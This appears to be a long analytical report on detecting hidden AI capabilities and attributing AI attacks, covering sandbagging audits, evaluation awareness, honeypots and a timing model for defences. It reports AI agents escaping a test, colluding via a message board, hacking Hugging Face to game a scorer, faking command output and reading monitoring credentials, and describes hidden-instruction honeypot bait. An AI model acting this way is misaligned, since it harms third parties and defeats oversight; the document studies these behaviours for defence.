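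Developers also look for sandbagging in transcripts of their own tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of that model's dangerous capabilities. If a check of this size finds no sandbagging, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but this limit applies only to sandbagging that the grader would always recognise. If the grader would miss half the cases, the limit doubles to 0.6%, and if it would miss all of them, the check provides no limit. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning, but Zvi doubts that this will stay true of future models.

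### Models that suspect a test

Testers face a related problem when a model can tell that it is in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how much it can do, and a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. The figure is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2 has hidden abilities.

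But such a high rate of suspicion makes it hard to find out whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The obvious method is to compare runs with and without suspicion. At this rate, only about 20 of 500 runs would be free of it, which is too few to reveal a modest difference.

Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect of test awareness by using tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether that awareness had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

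Surprisingly, a test can make models that suspect they are being tested look worse than they are. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that reasoned most about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

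That is somewhat reassuring about tests of behaviour, but the study did not measure whether suspicion affects scores on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also notes that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's documentation reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

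### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models, including some it had not released. It raised the rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Part of its argument was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But its listed limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities, and are aware of tests more often, than the company believes.

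METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the non-public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

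The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during the company's checks.

A conclusion that risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough harm depends on knowing what they can do. Most of that knowledge comes from tests, which show only the minimum a model can do. The conclusion could still be right, because the abilities testers missed may not be enough to matter, but it must be checked again whenever the models improve. Better measures of the models' intentions would make the conclusion depend less on limits to their abilities, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

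METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If the models had crossed the threshold, that was a long delay, even though the developer cooperated and the reviewer was an expert.

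### What a negative result supports

Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts at T and it fails every time. The testers can then be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 14%, but they can't conclude that it is unable to do T. If the true rate were 5%, they would still have a 36% chance of seeing 20 failures, and an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At the $168 that AISI paid for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run, those 50 attempts would cost about $8,400.

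The testers should therefore report what they tried. For example, they could write, "In 20 attempts of up to 48 hours each, with internet access and without safeguards, this version of the model did not complete T. Its success rate under these conditions is probably below 14%. We did not test it with further training, a larger budget or help from a skilled person." Ryan reports that Anthropic also advises developers to publish their statistical uncertainty and test configuration, because small choices, such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question, can change a result.

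Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle show that a model adds little to the risk of misuse, provided the testers are better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. Testers may have a version without safety training, for instance, or be able to train the model specifically for the dangerous task. It is reasonable to claim that testers have this advantage over amateurs, but much harder to defend that claim for a well-funded state. The claim also fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then do the same training. And it doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

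| Result | What testers may claim | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| No success in 20 attempts | The success rate under these conditions is probably below 14% | The model cannot do T |
| Expert testers with special access all fail | Attackers with less skill and access probably can't get this version to do T | Nobody can get it to do T |
| No sandbagging found in 1,000 transcripts | Sandbagging that the grader can recognise is rare in these tests | The model showed everything it can do |
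| A low score on a model's first day of testing | Elicitation so far has not brought the ability out | The model is below the threshold |

Positive results need equally careful wording. AISI said it had run Zero Energy without human defenders, and that a mistake in the network's set-up had given the models a better starting position than it intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

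A planner can use Bayes' rule to update on a negative result, taking the detection probability to be the chance that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The testers are the best people to estimate that chance and should report it. They should also date the report, since new scaffolding could make it obsolete even if the model doesn't change.

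## Detecting AI systems by what they do in the world

Testers can only examine models that somebody gives them, so the first people to notice an uncontrolled system may be those whose computers it breaks into. They see strange logins and commands, and have to work out which system produced them. The best-documented example so far is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### An attack by an unknown model

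On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials (passwords and access keys). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents ran the whole attack, much of it over a weekend. The company didn't know which model the agents used. It said they might have used a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, after someone "jailbroke" it (tricked it into ignoring its safety rules), or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

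Neither was right. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an undisclosed research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and did not control for some days.

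### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives a more complicated sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp what the message board meant |
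| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about systematic probing of the internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
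| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal credentials | An investigation began, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies found the link |

OpenAI had therefore noticed odd behaviour nearly eight weeks before it knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found the later activity on its own network without outside help, but needed Hugging Face's help to connect this activity to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. Two further matches supported the link. The name of an OpenAI server appeared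 in Hugging Face's evidence, and both companies had found the same account on a third company's service, which the agents used to store files.

The early signs were visible but ambiguous, and nobody connected them. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing is often a false alarm there, though it would be worrying if it came from a payroll server. Unauthorised internet access was a better indicator, because the tests did not call for it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

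Hugging Face had a short *detection lag*, the time from a system's creation to its recognition by those who must defend against it. Willison dates the start of the main model's training to 11 June, five weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. But the *warning time*, from recognition to the first serious harm, was negative, because Hugging Face recognised the system only from the damage it was doing.

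### What the traces showed

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of a detailed timeline that Hugging Face later published. The summary covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. That is about 163 actions an hour for 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds. No person types at that rate day and night, but a simple program can, so the speed is evidence of automation, not specifically of AI. Hugging Face had other reasons to suspect AI agents, since the intruder worked through a swarm of short-lived computing environments and appeared to use a *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools) built for security research.

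The company also had better evidence than most victims would. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer they had used as a base, and matched them against its server records. It used AI to reconstruct the events in hours instead of days, although it had to use an open-weight model because hosted models refused to analyse the attack code. A hospital with only its own server logs would know much less about an attack.

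Even so, Hugging Face could not identify the model from the traces. The intruder's skill was a poor guide to which model it was, since GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced parts of the attack. The traces also made it look as if there had been only one agent, and Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later examined about 1,300 transcripts from inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

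Hugging Face came closer to working out the aim. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected to hacking benchmarks, which a thief who wanted money would be unlikely to choose. Once the company knew about OpenAI's test, it inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions. The transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, show that some did. But the most common reason for joining the attack, which nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's servers, was to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked and trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it. The attack did not improve their scores.

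Investigators should also check whether the intruder could have altered the evidence. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes were easy to spot and seemed to be tests of the method. The agents also changed some activity logs, but not the originals from which the transcripts came. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. A more capable system might have used those credentials to stop the tool from raising alerts. Investigators should therefore keep at least one set of records on a system that an intruder cannot reach from the network under attack.

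OpenAI found that, during the attack on Hugging Face, its models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. It began notifying the owners, some of whom may have noticed nothing. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Willison (2026) relays in *Incident Report* that AISI's agents, which had also targeted real people during tests, took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, but did not succeed. A test that has escaped its limits is therefore a realistic explanation for a strange attack, though Hugging Face did not mention that possibility in July.

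### Searching with decoy servers

Researchers can set traps for AI agents instead of waiting for victims to come forward. One such trap is a *honeypot*, a decoy computer that is deliberately easy to break into and records what intruders do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoys built to catch AI agents by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. The decoys used 10 internet addresses in various countries. Some had names suggesting a defence ministry, and the researchers made sure that search engines popular with hackers listed them.

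Reworr and Volkov hid instructions to language models in the decoys' welcome messages, files and responses to common commands. One instruction was to type a meaningless command before doing anything else. Ordinary attack programs can't follow this instruction, and a person who follows it needs several seconds to read it and type the command. In the researchers' own trials, agents based on GPT-4o usually answered within 1.7 seconds. They therefore counted a visitor who obeyed as a potential AI agent, and one who also answered quickly as a confirmed agent.

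In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers* lists seven potential agents and one confirmed agent at an earlier point, when the total was 7,584,034. By June 2026, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 14 potential and three confirmed agents in 16,629,593 interactions, still about one in a million.

The potential cases are doubtful. In one session, the visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. In another, the visitor passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but would not reveal its original instructions. That session shows only that somebody had connected a language model to a hacking tool.

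The low count is weak evidence that capable AI attackers are rare, because the decoys cover very little of the internet. An agent that tried a million random addresses out of roughly 3.7 billion public ones would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching any of the 10 decoys. Listing the decoys on search engines improves those odds only for attackers who look for easy targets. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find something specific there, and a decoy with a military-sounding name would have been no use to them.

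The method also works less well on better models. Developers train models to resist hidden instructions, so a newer agent is more likely to ignore the bait. Some models now reason for a long time before they act, which could make them look as slow as a person. Attackers can also teach an agent to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) summarises related work in which a hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time with a prompt that listed the clues, compared with 19% without it. A decoy that catches today's ordinary agents may therefore have almost no chance of detecting the kind of system a planner worries about most.

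### Searching public posts

Researchers can also collect posts from ordinary users, who often share a screenshot when they see an AI system misbehave. In April 2026, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs used this method in *Scheming in the wild* to look for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users do not share.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI along with signs of scheming or shock and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one out of nine, where a five required clear evidence of misbehaviour for which innocent explanations were less plausible. Of these, 895 scored at least five. Removing repeated reports of the same event left 698 incidents,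 or about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

None of these incidents was catastrophic, and most were borderline. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored five, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report was somewhat doubtful. Another 152 scored six, 29 scored seven and one scored eight. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library, and when the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

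The figure of 698 also covers more than scheming, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues included behaviour that was misaligned or covert but not both, such as openly ignoring a user's instructions. Some screenshots may be fake, and some users may have mistaken an error for deception. The researchers told Claude to assume an innocent error when in doubt, but they could not check every report with the person who posted it. In a check of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

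Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming can't explain the whole rise. But more people may have given agents access to their files and accounts, which would create more incidents even if the models had not changed. Counting incidents per hour of agent use would help to distinguish wider use from a change in the models.

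This search suits some of the four kinds of hidden system better than others. It could reveal an unrecognised ability in a popular product, because any of its many users might post something surprising. It would probably miss a covert project, because the staff do not post their transcripts, and an uncontrolled system, because it has no user to post them. The Hugging Face attack came from hundreds of internal test runs, and nobody outside OpenAI could see the records at the time. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a program monitoring social media could flag an incident within minutes, while official databases can take weeks or months to add one.

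### A week of outages

Large disruptions also attract suspicion of AI when there is no trace of it. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the cluster drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

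Five prominent failures in one week could be chance, depending on how common such failures are. If they happen independently and average one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has five or more is about 17%. If they average two a week, it is about 94%. This calculation ignores how serious each failure was, and the grounding of flights was exceptional. Still, a cluster can seem more significant than it is because people forget the ordinary weeks.

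Bayes' rule shows how little such a cluster should change an analyst's mind. If a cluster like this is twice as likely when an uncontrolled system exists, it raises the probability of such a system from the invented 1% prior to about 2%. Suppose investigators would find signs of an intruder 70% of the time if one had caused the outages, and would wrongly report such signs 5% of the time if not. If they report none, the probability falls to about 0.6%, below the original 1%.

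This does not rule out an intruder skilful enough to leave no signs, but it gives no reason to believe in one. The evidence was much stronger at Hugging Face, where investigators had thousands of recorded commands and a list of stolen credentials. AI may have contributed to the November outages without attacking anything, because organisations were racing to repair software flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the outage at the National Security Agency.

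### Identifying the model

Once investigators have traces of an AI agent, they can try to work out which model produced them. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model and its harness from files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Usually, though, the victim sees only the commands and requests that reach its own computers.

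Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that get more information out of an intruder. To get the passwords they offer, the agent has to complete steps that look like normal office procedure, such as stating which model it is and writing a short note to justify each request. A model trained to resist hidden instructions may still cooperate, because the decoys don't depend on it obeying one.

Agents were surprisingly honest about their names, but not consistently. In 95% of test runs the agent gave at least one name, and in 32% it gave at least one false name. Many used the name of a retired model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 123 attempts, a Grok 4.6 agent used 41 different names, some of them in several spellings, and gave its true name only once. A simple rule, discarding names on a list of common false ones and taking the first that remains, gave the right answer in 89% of runs.

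If an agent gives no usable name, the researchers examine its writing. Their program splits the text into runs of two to five characters, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and produces an average profile. It compares this with stored profiles of known models and picks the closest. Using names and writing together, the method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Differences in timing and in how an agent handles passwords also reveal the harness, and the method identified the right one out of four harnesses in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give false names, the names became much less useful, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

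None of this would have let Hugging Face recognise OpenAI's internal model from its writing, because nobody outside OpenAI had a sample to compare. Worse, a program that always picks the closest profile will attribute every attack by an unannounced model to a known one. If one attack in ten came from unannounced models, the method's accuracy would fall from 90% to 81%. An investigator can reduce this error by treating a poor match as "unknown". Investigators could also ask the agent which model it is, since it might name an unannounced one. Developers could make unreleased models easier to identify by giving a trusted body samples of the models' writing.

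For hosted models, the developer's records offer a more direct test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account that runs it. The defender places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. The agent sends what it reads to the model, so the phrase ends up in the developer's logs, where the developer can search for it. An exact search works if the agent's operator isn't trying to evade it, and Chocron and colleagues report that their wider method also withstands attempts to disguise the text. But the developer has to search the right logs. If Hugging Face had planted such a phrase and OpenAI had searched only its customers' accounts, OpenAI would have found nothing, because the agents were running in an internal test.

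Identifying the person or state responsible may become harder. Security analysts often recognise a group of hackers by its habitual techniques. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that as different groups adopt AI agents, their techniques could become more alike, making this method less reliable. Even correctly identifying the model would not show who used it, since criminals, a state and a careless tester could all use the same one.

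### A procedure for attribution

An investigator can avoid some of these errors by listing the possible explanations before studying the evidence closely. The list should cover the dull ones as well as "a model nobody has announced", and for each one it should state what the investigator would expect to find:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault or a coincidence | A recent update or broken part explains each failure | Unknown accounts, stolen credentials, commands that no employee gave |
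| An ordinary attack program | The same fixed steps against every target | Sensible replies to text written for this target alone |
| People using AI tools | Long pauses, regular working hours | Hundreds of sessions that run for days without a break |
| A hosted model that a customer misuses | The developer finds the planted phrase in a customer's account | A thorough search of customer logs finds nothing |
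| An open-weight model | The writing matches, and the model can repeat the attack on a copy of the system | Repeated failures, even with a generous budget |
| A test that went wrong | The intruder looks for test material, or a tester's server names turn up | Developers and testing bodies check their own runs and find no match |
| A model nobody has announced | No known model matches the writing or can repeat the attack | A known model matches well and can repeat the attack cheaply |

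More than one row can be true. The Hugging Face attack was both a test that went wrong and the work of an unannounced model, with a known model playing a small part. An investigator should therefore ask separately which model acted, who operated it and what the aim was. Different answers can have very different consequences. Schneier remarks that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

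The last row is the hardest to settle. If a known model can repeat the attack, an unannounced one isn't needed to explain it, but may still have been responsible. If known models fail, that doesn't prove they are incapable of the attack, as with any negative test, so testers should give them at least as much computing power as the attacker seems to have used.

These invented figures show how the evidence might have changed the probabilities for an investigator at Hugging Face. The investigator starts with a 45% probability that a customer used a hosted model for the attack, 45% that the attack came from an open-weight model, and 10% that it came from an unannounced one. Developers then search their customer logs and find nothing, which would happen 10% of the time if a customer had used a hosted model, and always otherwise. Next, testers try to repeat the attack with open-weight models and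 fail, which would happen 20% of the time if an open-weight model had carried it out, and 90% of the time if another kind of model had.

| Possible model | At the start | After the log search | After the failed repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, misused by a customer | 45% | 8% | 18% |
| Open-weight | 45% | 76% | 41% |
| Unannounced | 10% | 17% | 41% |

An investigator who considered only the first two explanations, and started with a 50% probability for each, would end up 69% confident in the open-weight model explanation. Further evidence could not correct the omission of the other explanations, because an explanation that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

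The quickest check is to ask the developers. An investigator can privately send them the server names, account names and stolen credentials found in the traces, and ask them to search both their internal tests and their customers' accounts. Publishing such details might have alerted the attacker, and Hugging Face's public disclosure contained none. But OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, and if the two companies had compared records then, they might have found the link three days sooner. This check works only if the operator is willing to answer. A state running a covert project would have strong reasons to stay silent, and the investigator might never get beyond the 41%.

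## Whether defences must be ready before the system exists

Hugging Face learned of an unannounced model from the damage the model was doing. A defender in that position can shut an intruder out, but has no time to build anything new. Planners therefore need to know which defences can wait until somebody recognises a capable system and which they must start building earlier. Cryptographers have faced the same timing problem for years, because they expect quantum computers to break much of today's encryption.

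### Mosca's inequality

Secure websites, payments and software updates mostly rely on two kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody is publicly known to have built one. But the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that the public may not hear of the advances still needed "until it is too late", depending on who makes them.

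Michele Mosca, a mathematician at Waterloo, reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and a quantum computer able to break it is z years away. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

Suppose the last message under the old encryption is sent y years from now and must stay secret for x years after that. An adversary can record messages as they are sent and decrypt them once a machine can break the encryption, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". If that machine arrives within x + y years, the adversary can read some messages that must still be secret.

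The answer can depend on whether z is the time until a public machine or a secret one. Bernstein (2026) recalled that in 2023 he, a cryptographer, had estimated a 50% chance of a secret quantum computer breaking a standard RSA key by 2029, and a 50% chance of a public one doing so by 2032. Suppose an organisation needs four years to replace its encryption and its data stays sensitive for one year. On these estimates, counting from the end of 2026, its five-year total looks safe against the public machine, which is about six years away, but the organisation is already late for the secret one, which is about three years away.

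Replacing encryption usually takes longer than four years. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) write that a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to come into full use. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024, so at that pace they would be in full use between 2034 and 2044.

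The US government has set deadlines without waiting for proof that a quantum computer able to break current encryption exists. The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. NIST's final roadmap, published in October, deprecates the old algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to the National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*.

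### The same calculation for AI

Mosca's inequality concerns encrypted data. The version below is an informal adaptation to AI, not an established result. It counts in months from the creation of a system that can do task T:

- b is the preparation time, from the decision to build a defence until it works.
- h is the time from the system's creation to the first serious harm.
- l is the detection lag, from the system's creation to its recognition by defenders.

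The warning time is h − l. A planner who waits for recognition starts work in month l and finishes in month l + b. That is too late if

b > h − l

If b is greater than h, even a planner who heard about the system on the day it was created would finish the defences too late, so the work must start at least b − h months before the system exists.

Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build, defenders recognise the system two months after its creation, and the system does serious harm in month six. A planner who waits for recognition finishes in month 20, which is 14 months after the harm. To be ready in time, the planner has to start 12 months before anyone creates the system.

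| Preparation time | When work must start | Range if h = 6 and l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No more than h − l | Recognition is early enough | Up to 4 months |
| More than h − l, but no more than h | After creation but before recognition | Over 4 and up to 6 months |
| More than h | Before creation | Over 6 months |

Planners don't know whether the system exists until someone recognises it. In this example, if a defence takes more than four months to prepare, they therefore have to start without knowing.

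Faster detection helps some defences much more than others. If defenders recognised the system immediately, they could start a five-month defence then and still finish in time. The 18-month defence would still be 12 months late instead of 14, so for that defence, shortening the work matters far more than improving the search.

Averages can mislead when h is uncertain. Suppose a system is equally likely to do serious harm after three months or after 33, defenders recognise it after two, and a defence takes 12 months to prepare. The average warning time is 16 months, but there is a 50% chance of only one month's warning, which is too short if defenders waited to start. A planner should estimate the probability that b exceeds h − l instead of comparing averages.

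### The missing fire alarm

Preparation time includes the time people spend deciding whether to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will bring general agreement that it is time to act.

Yudkowsky's essay draws on a psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students in groups responded much less often. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he writes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He argues that there is no equivalent signal for AGI.

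Yudkowsky adds that experts won't provide a warning either, because important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists closest to them. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright said that human flight was 50 years away. Yudkowsky concludes, in a passage of the essay included in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that people who won't act under uncertainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

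This evidence is one-sided, because it includes only technologies that did arrive. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI, by contrast, had seemed ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a different objection in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace doubts that embarrassment explains so much inaction, and argues that people can start to act on a danger without any single alarm, as evidence builds up and more of them speak openly about it.

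Events in 2026 partly support both. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI announced AGI, and academics are still arguing about whether it exists, as Yudkowsky would expect. But people found it easier to agree about a specific danger. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Anthropic's Mythos made even the most reluctant people take AI's cybersecurity risks seriously. A planner who watches for AI to perform a particular task may get something like an alarm. But this one came after the model existed, so any defence that takes years to build would be late if work began only then.

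The slow response to quantum computing shows how long the decision to prepare defences can take. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Craig Gidney notes that Bitcoin started in 2009 and Ethereum in 2015, and that both were built on cryptography that Shor's 1994 algorithm can break. Gidney concedes that there were no quantum-resistant standards until 2024 and that the safer methods require more resources. But ITPro's *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (2026) cites a Bain & Company analysis which found that 90% of companies still have no defences against quantum attacks.

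ITPro contrasts this with the millennium bug, a date-handling flaw that the world spent $300 billion fixing before 2000, a deadline everyone knew. The federal deadlines for encryption may have a similar effect, because an official date lets people act without first agreeing about the evidence. Without one, delay adds to b. Six months of argument would turn the 18-month defence into a 24-month one, ready 20 months after the harm.

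### A first failure that nobody can undo

A late defence can still be useful. A bank whose defences are 14 months late may suffer attacks during that time but can protect itself afterwards. But some failures might leave nobody able to recover. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed in controlling a dangerously intelligent AI on the "first critical try", because a failure at that level would kill everyone, and nobody could learn from it as engineers usually learn from accidents.

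MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. People would then have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, without time for trial and error, about new weapons, seizures of power and the ownership of resources in space, as well as control of AI.

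The values of b, h and l stay the same if the first failure is permanent, but being one month late is then as bad as being 14 months late. Since all three values are uncertain, it makes sense in that case to start well before the latest date the calculation allows.

The argument applies only to some tasks. Any harm from Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI could be permanent, because by definition no group of people could stop or reverse the changes it made. A week-long blackout could kill many people, but the country would get its power back. The early internet also recovered from worms that did billions of dollars of damage and from attacks by teenagers that shut down major shopping sites, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. These recoveries are good evidence about similar attacks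 but weak evidence about an AI that could stop people from repairing the damage.

### What later AI could do instead

Some defensive work may be wasted because a future AI system could do it much faster. If that system arrives in t months and would then need b′ months, waiting gets the defence ready sooner if

t + b′ < b

If a job takes 18 months with today's tools, and a tool arriving in 12 months could do it in three, waiting for the tool finishes the job three months sooner than starting now, or one month later if the tool is four months late. MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as an example of work where waiting makes sense, because an AI that transforms the search for new drugs would soon overtake extra manual searching done today.

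They also describe several kinds of work that people can't leave to later AI. Some dangers arrive before the AI that could help with them. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable systems that came later.

Other opportunities close early. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons that may shape how many drones they build later. The United States and China might also agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will develop it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

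Some work is also slow for reasons that AI can't easily change. It takes years to negotiate treaties, set up institutions and train people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

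Faster research can therefore make the timing problem worse. Suppose the 18-month defence consists of three months of design and 15 months of purchasing, installation and training. If AI makes design ten times as fast, b falls from 18 months to 15.3. But if it also helps attackers do harm in a tenth of the time, h falls from 6 months to 0.6. Defenders would then have to start 14.7 months before the system is created, instead of 12.

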